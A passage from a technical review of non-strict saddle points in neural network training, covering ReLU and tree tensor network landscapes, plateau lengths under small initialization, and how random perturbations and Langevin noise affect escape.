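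Their class omits saddles with a neuron whose incoming weight and bias are both zero. It also omits some saddles at which the network outputs a constant and no neuron is active inside the interval. To see why the second group is difficult, suppose the target is x on the interval from 0 to 1 and the network outputs the constant ½. One neuron computes max(x − 1, 0), which is zero on the whole interval, and its outgoing weight is also zero. Raising its bias by t activates it between 1 − t and 1, where its average output is t/2. If its outgoing weight becomes h, the loss changes by about −ht²/2. This change is third order, so the saddle is non-strict. A small change in bias activates the neuron on only a small fraction of the data here, whereas with finitely many training points it can activate a neuron at its kink on a whole data point at once.

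At half of the nearby points, t is negative and the neuron is dead. Gradient descent does not change a dead neuron, so if all the other neurons are dead too, the loss stays at 1/12. Such networks are true local minima, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent avoids them.

Cheridito and colleagues obtain convergence to a global minimum only when the final loss is already low. If m is the slope of the target and ℓ the length of the interval, the loss at a critical point where every neuron has a nonzero incoming weight or bias is either zero or

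m²ℓ³/(12(n + 1)⁴), for some even n from 0 to N.

For the target x on the unit interval and four neurons, these values are 1/12, 1/972 and 1/7,500. If gradient descent converges to a loss below 1/972, that loss is almost surely zero. The theorem does not show that gradient descent converges, and it gives no time bound.

Deeper ReLU networks again have a non-strict saddle at the origin. Applying a ReLU never increases a vector's length, so in a network with N weight layers and no biases, the output is at most of order r^N when the weights are at distance r from the origin. With three or more layers, the loss can therefore decrease only at third order or higher in r. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to deeper networks, but with a much longer proof.

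### Tree tensor networks and parity

Furman and colleagues prove more about the whole landscape by studying tree tensor networks, which are nonlinear but still algebraic. The leaves of the tree receive the inputs, each node combines the vectors it receives and passes the result to its parent, and the root produces the output. Each node is linear in each of its inputs separately, as multiplication is. If every node has only one input, the tree is a chain and the model is a deep linear network. With two inputs per node, the network can compute any logical formula that uses each variable once.

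Their main theorem concerns minimum-norm points, where the sum of squared parameters is as small as possible for the function the network computes. If the network can represent the target exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point passes only through minimum-norm points. Even without this condition, a continuous path leads from any point with positive loss to a point with lower loss, and the loss never rises along the way.

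The theorem fails without the minimum-norm condition. Furman and colleagues construct a network with three leaves and a root that has a local minimum with positive loss. To fit the missing part of the target, three unused rows of weights, one in each leaf, must grow together, which would lower the loss at third order. But the root contains leftover entries that have no effect while these rows are zero. Once the rows grow, these entries produce unwanted outputs and raise the loss at second order. The squared parameters at this point sum to 14. Removing the leftover entries reduces the sum to 8 without changing the output, and the new point is not a local minimum.

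A second theorem locates the saddles by showing that, at every critical point that isn't a global minimum, some connection in the tree carries fewer independent components than its size allows. This resembles the deep linear case, where a network at a saddle above the lowest loss has learned only some of the components. Furman and colleagues checked both theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

Their example of a very flat saddle is the parity of n bits, where n is a power of two and at least 4. The tree has n − 1 nodes, including n/2 leaves that read two bits each. At the saddle, every weight is ½, and the network outputs ½ for "odd" and ½ for "even" whatever the input. Near this point, the loss falls no faster than the distance from it raised to the power n/2 + 1.

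The proof expands the change in the network's output into a sum of terms, one for each set of nodes whose weights change while the other nodes keep their old weights. Only terms that correlate with the current error can lower the loss. That error always has magnitude ½, and its sign flips whenever a single bit flips.

If one leaf keeps its old weights, the term does not depend on that leaf's two bits, because those weights are all equal. The error averages to zero over those bits, so the term is uncorrelated with it. A term with an unchanged root is also uncorrelated with the error, because the root gives "odd" and "even" the same value, while the error has opposite signs for the two. Only terms in which all n/2 leaves and the root change can therefore lower the loss, and each contains at least n/2 + 1 small factors. The remaining part of the squared loss can only raise it.

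For 8 bits, the power in the bound is 5. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true power is n − 1, one factor for every node, and their numerical checks for 4 and 8 bits agree with this.

This result and the known hardness of parity concern different problems. Michael Kearns proved that no learner that relies on averages over the data, as full-batch gradient descent does, can learn the parity of every unknown subset of the bits in polynomial time. His theorem does not cover a single fixed target, such as the parity of all n bits, because a learner could have that answer built in from the start.

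The saddle result describes the landscape near one point. It does not show that training from ordinary starting points gets close to that point, or that no faster route goes around it. Furman and colleagues also note that noise might push training out of a flat saddle by chance.

### Residual networks and transformers

There appears to be no classification of saddles for deep smooth networks, deep ReLU networks, residual networks or transformers. Wu and colleagues list convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers as future work. The embedding results give many critical points of wide networks, but a wide network can also have critical points that do not come from a narrower one.

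The results for the origin do not carry over directly to residual networks, which add each block's input to its output. For a single block, f = v·(a + W₂σ(W₁a)) with σ(0) = 0, the point with all weights zero is usually not critical, because the input reaches v directly and gives it a nonzero gradient. There is a critical point where W₁ and W₂ are zero and v is the best linear fit. The error there is uncorrelated with the input, so the second-order effect of W₂W₁ on the loss vanishes and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. If the error is correlated with the square of some linear combination of inputs, and σ is GELU, the loss falls at third order in some direction, so this point is a non-strict saddle.

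Transformers also have skip connections, and their attention layers multiply more matrices together. The query and key matrices determine which positions in the text a layer uses, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. If all four are zero, the layer weights every position equally. Using some positions more than others can then help only if all four matrices change, so any benefit appears only at fourth order. Non-strict saddles are therefore likely in transformers too. However, this argument covers only layers with zero weights, and training normally starts from random weights.

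## How long does training stay near a non-strict saddle?

How long training stays near a saddle depends mainly on how many layers have small weights and how small those weights are. With two such layers, the time grows logarithmically as the weights shrink, and with three or more it grows as a power law. Training from very small weights therefore goes through long plateaus, where the loss hardly changes. It is much less certain that training from ordinary starting weights comes close to non-strict saddles.

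### Two saddles with the same loss

Achour and colleagues compared strict and non-strict saddles by training a linear network with five layers of weights, ten inputs, four outputs and hidden layers of width 10. The data were 100 random examples whose inputs and desired outputs were independent. Every run started near a saddle at the best fit of rank 2, where the network has learned two of the four components of the data. The saddle was strict in 10,000 runs and non-strict in another 10,000.

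Only the first and last layers block the two missing components at the strict saddle, while all five layers block them at the non-strict saddle, so its degree of descent is 5. Under gradient flow, halving the distance to such a saddle makes escape take about eight times as long.

Achour and colleagues started each run at a saddle, after adding Gaussian noise about 10 per cent of the size of each weight matrix. They trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. They counted a run as escaped at the first epoch (pass through the data) in which the loss was more than halfway down to that of the best rank-3 fit. Adam left the strict saddles quickly but usually needed many more epochs to leave the non-strict ones. The paper gives histograms of the escape epochs but no averages.

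The network computes the same function and has the same loss at both saddles, so the difference in escape time must come from the surrounding landscape or from the noise. The noise was proportional to the size of the three middle matrices, which are larger at the strict saddle, so it was about 2.2 times stronger there. Equally strong noise would have shortened the stay near the non-strict saddles, so the gap in the histograms is probably somewhat too large. But the delay appeared even though training used Adam, which takes larger steps than gradient descent where gradients are small.

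Every run started near a saddle, so the experiment shows how long training stays there but not whether training would get there by itself.

### Counting the small layers

Rawal and DeWeese derive a law for the length of the first plateau in deep networks with smooth activations. They assume the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the other layers start with weights of ordinary size. The nearby saddle is then the point where all the weights in the first r layers are zero.

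For a linear chain, the law follows from the growth rate in an earlier section. If r small weights all equal w, they grow at a rate of about κΓw^(r−1), where κ is the product of the other weights and Γ is the average of ba. Integrating from w = ε to a fixed small threshold ϑ gives the escape time. The last two columns use κΓ = 1 and ϑ = 0.1.

| r | Escape time | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
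| 1 | (ϑ − ε)/(κΓ) | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | ln(ϑ/ε)/(κΓ) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | (1/ε − 1/ϑ)/(κΓ) | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | (1/ε² − 1/ϑ²)/(2κΓ) | 4,950 | 500,000 |
| 6 | (1/ε⁴ − 1/ϑ⁴)/(4κΓ) | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |

In a nonlinear network, the small layers are matrices that need not stay equal in size, and the activation distorts the signal. Rawal and DeWeese handle this by tracking two numbers, Y and λ. Y is the square of the factor by which the first layer amplifies the input direction that correlates with the target. λ is the overlap between the target and the output of the network's linear approximation.

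They prove that Y grows at a rate proportional to λ, and that λ grows at a rate at least proportional to Y^(r−1). Dividing the second rate by the first shows that λ² grows at least in proportion to Yʳ. The growth rate of Y is therefore at least proportional to Y^(r/2), so the amplification factor √Y grows at a rate at least proportional to (√Y)^(r−1), as w does in the chain. The layers of ordinary size barely move before the escape, so treating them as fixed introduces little error.

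As ε shrinks, the escape time of the nonlinear network stays constant for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for r ≥ 3. In each case it is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the vector ⟨ba⟩, which is the average of the desired output times the input. The width, the activation and the number of ordinary-sized layers affect only the constant factor. For example, the escape time of a twenty-layer network with two small layers (r = 2) grows only as log(1/ε).

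### How well the law predicts escape

Rawal and DeWeese tested the law with tanh networks for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted the constant at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other values. The predictions agreed closely with the median escape times over 12 random initializations. Because the constant was fitted separately for each r, the experiment tests how the escape time depends on ε, not its absolute length.

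When a target is a sum of several features, the features' contributions to ⟨ba⟩ can partly cancel, and the law then predicts a slower escape. In a separate test over a range of such targets, Γ predicted the escape time with an average error of 0.8 per cent. Three alternative measures that ignored the angles between the contributions were off by 38 to 49 per cent.

The law also held for inputs from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Some targets were artificial and others came from the class labels. A constant fitted to a single MNIST condition also worked for CIFAR-10. The predictions held for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, although the theorem covers only gradient flow.

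The law applies only when the network has a single output, the activation is smooth with value zero and positive slope at zero, and Γ is positive. For a target such as a³ − 3a with Gaussian a, Γ is zero, so any escape happens through higher-order terms and on a different timescale. The law also describes only the first escape. By then the network has learned part of the target's linear component, and the nonlinear part may cause further delays.

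### From saddle to saddle

If every layer starts small, r is the full depth L. Jacot, Ged and colleagues had already found this case for deep linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021). When all layers start at scale α, the escape time grows like log(1/α) for L = 2 and like α^(−(L−2)) for deeper networks.

Jacot and colleagues also prove that, as α shrinks to zero, gradient flow leaves the origin along a path on which every weight matrix has rank 1 and heads for a critical point where the network has learned a single component. The proof requires the data to have a single strongest component. The result holds with probability 1 for networks with up to three layers, but they prove only a probability of at least ½ for deeper networks because they could not rule out that the flow gets stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it. They conjecture that the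 probability is 1 at every depth.

They also conjecture that training continues through a sequence of saddles of increasing rank. In one run, a four-layer network of width 100 fitted a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, and its loss plateaued at ranks 0, 1 and 2. At a saddle of rank r on this path, every weight matrix has rank r, so the saddle is non-strict by the rank condition of Achour and colleagues. Non-strict saddles are rare among the saddles of a deep linear network, but training from very small weights appears to go from one to the next.

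Small initial weights can be worth using despite the plateaus. In another experiment, Jacot and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries. The network predicted the missing entries no better than a guess of zero when its initial weights were large, but its error approached zero when they were small, because training then fit low-rank matrices before higher-rank ones.

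*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the saddle at the origin when the activation has a kink. The Taylor expansion fails there, but multiplying all the weights by a small number c still multiplies the leading change in the loss by c^L. The motion of the weights therefore separates into a direction and a size. The direction settles first, and then the size grows by the same power law as in linear networks.

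In the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are nearly rank 1, but those of the first layers need not be. In an example from Bantzis and colleagues, with eight points on a circle and alternating labels, a three-layer network leaves the origin at speed 0.5 if its first matrix has rank 2, but at most 0.414 if all its matrices have rank 1. Wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

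They also trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST from small weights and saw two plateaus. After the first, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second large singular value appeared towards the end of training. This resembles the way rank rises in steps in linear networks, but their theorems cover only the first escape. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network.

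*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to convolutional and attention-based networks. In its framework, training moves from solutions that need few hidden units to solutions that need more, where a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

A staircase-shaped loss curve can occur without non-strict saddles. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern in two-layer networks that start with small weights. During each plateau, inactive neurons slowly turn towards a useful direction, and the loss drops when one of them grows. Each component's contribution depends on a product of weights from only two layers, so the loss usually falls at second order near these saddles, and the delay is logarithmic.

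### Slow training far from the origin

Long delays can also occur without small initial weights. Shamir (2018) proved in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* that, under two standard initializations, gradient descent on a chain of N weights needs a number of steps exponential in N.

The first, Xavier initialization, draws each weight at random with mean 0 and variance 1. Individual weights are not small, since a Gaussian weight has an expected size of about 0.8. But each weight's gradient is proportional to the product of the others, and in a chain of 50 weights the expected size of that product is about 0.00002. In the formula for the chain, the problem is κ, which shrinks exponentially with depth. Larger steps don't solve this, because the theorem holds even for step sizes that grow exponentially with N.

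The second initialization sets every weight close to 1. If the desired product is −1, at least one weight must pass through zero to change the product's sign. All the weights first shrink together, which takes training from an ordinary starting point into the flat region, and progress slows long before the weights reach the origin. With 50 weights at 0.7, the gradient for each is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Eventually one weight becomes negative, the others grow again, and the chain converges.

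Chains are a special case because a single number cannot go from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, whereas a matrix can avoid zero. Shamir therefore also trained networks of 25 × 25 matrices to reach minus the identity matrix, with depths from 2 to 8 and 50 runs for each setting. The number of steps again appeared to grow exponentially with depth under Xavier initialization and when the matrices started very close to the identity, but not when they started with more random variation around it. After further experiments with other objectives, he concluded that exponential delay is "not particularly common" in such networks.

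### Does ordinary training come close?

In wide linear networks, how long training stays near a saddle depends on the scale of the initial weights. Jacot and colleagues give every initial weight the variance w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers, and calculate the distance from the starting point to the nearest saddle and to the nearest global minimum. As w grows, the starting point approaches a saddle if γ is above 1 and a global minimum if γ is below 1. At γ = 1, both distances stay roughly constant.

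To keep the output of an L-layer network at a steady size as the width grows, γ has to be 1 − 1/L. Because this is below 1, widening the network moves the starting point away from the nearest saddle, but only slowly. Making a four-layer network a hundred times wider multiplies the distance to the nearest saddle by about 1.8, though it divides the distance to the nearest minimum by about 5.6. In experiments with four-layer networks, the plateaus disappeared with growing width for γ below 1, kept the same length at γ = 1 and became longer for γ above 1.

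For nonlinear networks, a direct approach is to search the landscape for critical points, but Newton-type searches can stall where the gradient lies in a direction of zero curvature. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with a function that depends on x as x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x. Its only critical point is at x = −3, but a search can also stall near x = √2, where the curvature is zero and the slope has a local minimum of about 3.3.

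They then ran 100 searches on a small network with two hidden layers, trained to reproduce MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14 per cent of the searches ended at likely critical points. Another 28 per cent ended in regions where the gradient lay almost entirely in directions of near-zero curvature, and the remaining 58 per cent did neither. On a linear network, the same method did find true critical points.

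The points that were probably critical had the same loss as a network with all parameters zero, and their Hessians had a few negative eigenvalues. They may therefore resemble the strict saddles of the three-weight chain, which lie around the non-strict saddle at the origin. Frye and colleagues suspect that some of the network's saddles are non-strict, because many Hessians were singular where the gradient was very small.

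Ordinary training on the same loss did not come close to any critical point. The gradient norm stayed between about 0.01 and 7, while the threshold for a critical point in the searches was 0.00001. This evidence comes from one very small network, and training can slow down noticeably without the gradient norm falling below that threshold.

Larger networks do show staircase-like loss curves. James Simon and colleagues observed them in self-supervised residual networks. Alexander Atanasov and colleagues observed them in convolutional networks and vision transformers, where the curves depended on a setting that controls how strongly the network learns features. In transformers that learn to predict the next symbol, Aditya Varre and colleagues found near-stationary points at which the transformer uses fewer of the preceding symbols than the task requires. These results make it plausible that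 realistic architectures pass near saddles during training, but a flat loss curve is not enough to determine the degree of descent.

### Plateaus with other causes

Some plateaus come from the target rather than from small weights. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure this with the leap. If the target is a sum of products of inputs, the leap is the largest number of new inputs the network must pick up at once when it learns the products in the best order.

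The target a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃ has leap 1, because each term adds one new input to those already learned. The product a₁a₂a₃ alone has leap 3, because no smaller part of it correlates with the target. For d inputs, the conjectured training time for stochastic gradient descent is about d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 for the first target and a million for the second. A version of this conjecture has been proved for two-layer networks with Gaussian data, under extra technical assumptions.

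A weak correlation between inputs and target can also cause a long plateau. The escape time is proportional to 1/Γ even with one small layer, so features that nearly cancel can delay training without a non-strict saddle. A series of strict saddles can also delay gradient descent exponentially, as in the construction of Du and colleagues. Other plateaus are true local minima, such as the last one in the ReLU experiment of Wu and colleagues.

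Repeating a run with smaller initial weights can help separate these causes. If Γ is positive and the law of Rawal and DeWeese applies, halving ε leaves the length of the first plateau about the same when one layer is small, adds a fixed amount of time when two are, and makes the plateau about four times as long when four are.

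## Can a random perturbation escape a non-strict saddle?

A random perturbation can usually start an escape from a non-strict saddle, but the escape may be slow. After a single displacement of size r, the escape time grows as a power of 1/r, whereas at a strict saddle it grows only as the logarithm of 1/r. Noise that continues throughout training shortens the escape time and can move a run away from a saddle where it would otherwise stay. But the drawbacks of such noise grow with the number of parameters, and no theorem seems to guarantee a fast escape from non-strict saddles in general.

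The escape times given below for simple functions are illustrative calculations, not published results.

### One displacement

The chain of three weights, with loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², has a non-strict saddle at the origin with degree of descent 3. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. Near the origin the loss is about ½ − w₁w₂w₃, so a small displacement lowers it when the product of the weights is positive. A random direction satisfies this with probability one half.

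The other half of the displacements also lead to escape, but later. If the product is negative, gradient flow shrinks all three weights until the smallest passes through zero and changes sign. The product is then positive, and all three weights grow. Escape takes about 180 time units from (1, 2, 2)/300 and about 360 from (−1, 2, 2)/300, both of which are 0.01 from the origin. At a tenth of that distance, both times are ten times as long, because the gradient near the origin scales with the square of the distance.

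Perturbed gradient descent would stop long before that. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and ℓ = ρ = 1, and ignoring logarithmic corrections, it perturbs the point by at most 10⁻⁴ and applies its stopping test after 100 steps, but escaping from that distance takes roughly 18,000 steps.

For x²y + y², a random perturbation is much less likely to land at lower loss. The thin region below the saddle's value fills only about 2r/(3π) of a disc of radius r, or 2 per cent at r = 0.1. The perturbation rarely needs to land there to escape, though, because gradient flow from almost every other point first slides into the curved valley and then follows it down.

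The escape time depends on how far the displacement moves x, and is about 1/(2x²). If the displacement is uniform over a disc of radius 0.1, half of the escapes take longer than about 300. In 13 per cent of cases the displacement lands within 0.01 of the y-axis, and the escape takes more than 5,000. The probability of never escaping is zero, but the average escape time is infinite because escapes from points very close to the y-axis, though rare, take so long.

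The saddle of x³ + y² is different because it traps a whole half-plane. A random displacement from the saddle itself escapes with probability one half. A run still approaching from the trapped side, at distance x, needs a displacement longer than x. Perturbed gradient descent with ε = 10⁻⁴ adds no perturbation until the gradient has fallen to about 10⁻⁴, at x = 0.0058. The Lipschitz constant ℓ is 2 here, so the displacement is at most 0.00005, more than 100 times too short. A displacement drawn from a disc of radius 0.01 would cross with probability 15 per cent, and a few attempts would probably be enough.

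Having many parameters makes a single displacement less effective. In d dimensions, a displacement of length r in a random direction has a component of only about r/√d along any particular direction. If the loss falls along a single line, this lengthens the escape as follows:

- At a strict saddle with curvature −1, the escape time increases by ½ ln d, which is 7 for a million parameters.
- For k = 3, the escape time is √d times as long, or 1,000 times for a million parameters.
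- For k = 4, it is d times as long, or a million times.

The logarithmic dependence on dimension that Jin and colleagues proved therefore cannot hold for such saddles if the displacement stays the same size.

A single random displacement, if drawn from a distribution with a density, is a random start close to the saddle. The theorem on gradient flow by Achour and colleagues (2025) therefore applies, and the flow almost never returns to the origin of the three-weight chain. They also prove that the origin of a deep linear network of any width satisfies the theorem's curvature condition if the inputs and desired outputs are correlated. However, wide networks generally fail the theorem's other condition, that the critical points be isolated.

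### Noise that continues

A method can also add noise at every step. The usual model is gradient flow with Brownian motion W:

dθ = −∇L(θ)dt + √(2D) dW

Here D sets the strength of the noise. Without a gradient, the change in each parameter after time t would be random with variance 2Dt. Physicists call this equation overdamped Langevin dynamics. With step size η, it corresponds to adding a Gaussian random number with standard deviation √(2Dη) to every parameter at every step.

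Along a straight path down from the saddle, with the loss sᵏ/k below the saddle's value, the equation becomes

ds = s^(k−1)dt + √(2D) dW

Close to the saddle the slope is negligible and s performs a random walk, which takes a time of about s²/D to reach distance s. From there the slope needs a time of about s^(−(k−2)) to finish the escape. The two times are equal at s = D^(1/k), so the whole escape takes a time of order

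D^(−(1−2/k))

With D = 10⁻⁶, this is 100 for k = 3, 1,000 for k = 4 and 10,000 for k = 6. The mean escape times below include the constant factors. The last column gives the escape time after a single displacement of 0.001 along the path. The comparison is fair because noise with D = 10⁻⁶ moves each parameter by a similar distance, about 0.0014, in one unit of time.

| k | Distance at which the slope takes over | Mean time with continuing noise | Time after one displacement |
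|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 330 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1,200 | 500,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 9,000 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |

At a strict saddle, continuing noise has no advantage over a single displacement, because negative curvature immediately amplifies the first small push. At a flat saddle the advantage is very large, because the random walk keeps adding to the distance from the saddle during the long period when the slope has almost no effect. Even at an extremely flat saddle, the random walk alone reaches distance 1 in a mean time of 1/(2D), which is 500,000 here.

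Continuing noise also lets a run escape from the trapped side of a saddle such as that of x³ + y². The slope carries the run towards the saddle, and the noise then carries it across. For k = 3, a run that starts far up on the trapped side escapes after a mean time of 500, compared with 330 from the saddle itself.

The noise strength depends on the method. The unit-length noise of Ge and colleagues corresponds to D = η/(2d), so reducing the step size also weakens the noise. With η = 0.01 and a million parameters, D is 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the time scale for k = 4 is about 14,000, which corresponds to 1.4 million steps.

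Training runs usually do reduce the step size as they proceed, and the noise may then fade before it has carried the run across. Karatapanis (2018), in *One-dimensional System Arising in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, works out when this happens for a single parameter. The step size at step n is 1/n^γ, with γ between ½ and 1. The noise in the gradient is bounded, has zero mean and never becomes too weak. The saddle resembles that of x³, with a slope proportional to |x|^(k−1) that leads towards it on one side and away from it on the other. The critical value of γ is

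½ + 1/(2(k − 1))

which is 0.75 for k = 3 and 0.625 for k = 5. If γ is below the critical value, the run converges to the saddle with probability zero. If γ is above it, the run converges there with positive probability, as long as it can still come near the saddle late in training.

The threshold comes from comparing two distances. For k = 3, a run on the trapped side is about n^(−(1−γ)) from the saddle after n steps, and the remaining noise can move it by about n^(−(γ−½)). The noise can carry it across only if the second distance shrinks more slowly than the first, which requires γ < 0.75. The classical schedule 1/n therefore reduces the noise too quickly. The same schedule is safe at strict saddles, according to the theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues. Karatapanis's result gives no escape times, but it shows that, in one dimension, some schedule works for a saddle of any finite degree.

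### Barriers and flat passes

Noise takes far longer to leave a local minimum than a saddle, because it has to carry the parameters uphill. The classical estimate for one parameter is the Eyring–Kramers law. If B is the height of the barrier, h₀ the curvature at the minimum and −h₁ the curvature at the top, the mean time to cross is about

(2π/√(h₀h₁)) e^(B/D)

A barrier can make escape much slower. For the saddle of x³ + y² with D = 10⁻⁶, the mean escape time is about 160. Adding the penalty (α/2)(x² + y²) turns the saddle into a local minimum with a barrier of height α³/54. For α = 0.1, the barrier is 18.5 times D, and the mean escape time rises to about 7 × 10⁹. For α = 0.01, the barrier is only 0.02 times D, so it barely slows the escape, and the point behaves like the saddle even though it is technically a local minimum.

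Furman and colleagues use this contrast to argue that their flat parity saddle could still slow noisy training. They model stochastic gradient descent by the equation above, with noise of equal strength in all directions, an assumption they call unrealistic but useful for a qualitative picture. In this model, the delay at a bad local minimum grows exponentially as the noise weakens. Their saddle has no barrier and so avoids this exponential delay, but finding the way down may take several coordinated changes, and the slope along it is very weak at first. They caution that, with noise, flatness may not be enough to make training hard, and that the escape path may also have to be hard to find by chance. They leave a rigorous analysis for future work.

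The closest rigorous result comes from Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*. They study the mean time to travel from one minimum to another over the saddle that separates them. The usual formula divides by the curvature along the way down, so it would give an infinite time at a non-strict saddle. Berglund and Gentz prove that the true time is finite. The exponential factor for the climb from the minimum remains, and for a loss that falls like s⁴ on either side of the saddle, the factor in front of it grows like D^(−1/4). For a general even k it grows like

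D^(−(k−2)/(2k))

With D = 10⁻⁶ this equals 32 for k = 4 and 100 for k = 6, and it stays below 1,000 for every k. The exponent is half that for an escape starting at the saddle. A flat pass delays the crossing by a power of the noise strength, which is small compared with the exponentially long time needed to climb to the pass.

Flatness can even speed up escape. Berglund and Gentz also treat a strict saddle where the loss rises only as the fourth power of distance in one sideways direction. This makes the pass wider than usual and shortens the crossing time by a factor of order D^(1/4).

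Their theorem covers x²y + y² when this shape forms the pass between two minima. Their change of coordinates turns the function into −x⁴/4 + y², the same form that completing the square gives. The theorem does not cover x³ + y², which is not a saddle by their definition because it does not separate two valleys. The theorem describes the limit of vanishing noise for a fixed number of parameters, so the approximation may be poor with billions of parameters and noise of realistic strength.

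Under noise, the distinction between strict and non-strict saddles also matters little when the curvature is small. If the loss falls like λs²/2 + s⁴/4, the curvature λ speeds up the escape noticeably only when it is larger than about √D. With D = 10⁻⁶, this threshold is about 0.001, so a strict saddle whose most negative eigenvalue is −0.0001 takes about as long to escape as a non-strict one. The review *Kramers' law* (2011) explains that the usual formula for crossing times applies again once the curvature is clearly nonzero.

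### The costs in many dimensions

Noise that covers all directions also disturbs the parameters that training has already set correctly. In a direction with positive curvature h, the slope pulls the parameter back while noise of strength D pushes it away, and the variance settles at D/h. The average extra loss from that direction is ½h × D/h = D/2, whatever the curvature.

With m curved directions, the extra loss is mD/2. For D = 10⁻⁶, the extra loss is negligible with a hundred curved directions, 0.5 with a million and 500 with a billion. Keeping it to 0.01 or less with a billion curved directions requires D to be at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The escape time scale is then about 3,700 for k = 3, 220,000 for k = 4 and 14 million for k = 6. With a step size of 0.01, the number of steps is a hundred times these values.

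Turning down the noise after the escape can prevent lasting harm. But it is hard to tell when a run has escaped, because a non-strict saddle looks much like a minimum from nearby.

In many dimensions the noise can also block the escape that it is meant to produce. Consider the loss

L = −x⁴/4 + ½(1 + x²)(y₁² + … + y_m²)

The origin is a non-strict saddle, and the loss falls along the x-axis like −x⁴/4. The valley around this axis becomes narrower with distance from the saddle. Under gradient flow

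dx/dt = x³ − x(y₁² + … + y_m²)

Without noise, the y coordinates soon vanish and x grows. Noise keeps each y² at about D on average, so the second term pulls x back with strength mD. This pull is stronger than the slope whenever |x| < √(mD).

With m = 10,000 and D = 10⁻⁶, the pull is the stronger force up to a distance of 0.1. It has the same effect on x as a barrier of height m²D²/4, which is 25 times D, and raises the mean escape time from about 1,200 to about 10¹³. Reducing D to 10⁻⁸ lowers the barrier to a quarter of D and the escape time to the order of 10,000, so weaker noise makes escape much faster here.

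This loss is deliberately simple. In a valley that widens on the way down, the noise instead helps x move downhill. Whether noise helps or hinders escape in a network depends on how the curvature in all the other directions changes along the escape path, and the degree of descent alone does not determine that.

A further difficulty arises if the loss falls only when many parameters change in the right way at once. Suppose that the loss near a saddle changes by

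y² − max(x₁, 0) × max(x₂, 0) × … × max(x_m, 0)

The loss falls only if all m of the x coordinates are positive. A displacement in a random direction achieves this with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a billion for m = 30. At all other points the gradient in the x coordinates is zero, so gradient descent has no information about which signs to change. Escape is much easier when the product is of ordinary weights in a deep linear chain, because half of all directions lower the loss immediately and gradient flow corrects the sign in most of the others.

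### Guarantees that do not need strictness

Some theorems on Langevin methods do not require a negative eigenvalue. Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, study a method that adds Gaussian noise to stochastic gradient descent. The noise strength D stays fixed as the step size shrinks. The method starts at a random point in a bounded region, stays inside that region, and returns the visited point with the lowest loss.

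Their main theorem lets the user choose any target set U with positive volume, such as all points whose loss is at least 0.1 below the saddle's. If the loss is smooth and bounded and the step size is small enough, the run comes close to the target with high probability. The number of steps is at most

M / min(1, C)⁴

where M is a polynomial in the number of parameters, the noise level and the smoothness constants. The theorem makes no assumption about the Hessian at saddles, so it applies to non-strict ones too.

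The difficulty lies in C, which Zhang and colleagues call the restricted Cheeger constant. They weight each point by e^(−L/D), so that points with low loss count more. For every region outside the target, they then divide the weight of its boundary by the weight of its interior, and C is the smallest such ratio. A region that holds a lot of weight but has only a narrow or high-loss exit makes C small. C is always positive, but a local minimum behind a barrier of height B makes it exponentially small in B/D.

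They also provide a way to bound C from below. If someone can find a vector field φ, with length at most 1, such that a small step along −φ never leaves the bounded region, then C is at least the smallest value, outside the target, of

φ·∇L/D − div φ

where div φ is the divergence, the rate at which the field spreads out. The direction −φ acts as a guide to the exit.

This test is encouraging for x²y + y². Let u = y + x²/2 be the height above the valley floor, and take φ = (−x/2, u/4 + x²/2). Then φ·∇L = (u² + x⁴)/2, which is never negative, and div φ = −¼, so the expression is at least ¼ everywhere near the saddle, however weak the noise. This non-strict saddle does not by itself make the bound exponentially large, although a full guarantee would also have to deal with the rest of the landscape. For the loss with the narrowing valley, by contrast, C contains a factor of about e⁻²⁵ when m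 = 10,000 and D = 10⁻⁶, and the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/C.

Nobody seems to have found a useful lower bound on C around the non-strict saddles of neural networks. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for general smooth losses, with some conditions at the edge of the region, and it leads to a polynomial number of steps to reach an approximate second-order stationary point. These points include non-strict saddles, so a run that arrives at a non-strict saddle may already have reached its target. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a point need not be close to any local minimum.

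*On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Chen, Du and Tong, 2019) analyses the method more directly and obtains shorter times than Zhang and colleagues. In some cases, the time to reach a point with a small gradient does not depend on the number of parameters. These bounds have the same limitation, since they concern only first- and second-order stationary points.

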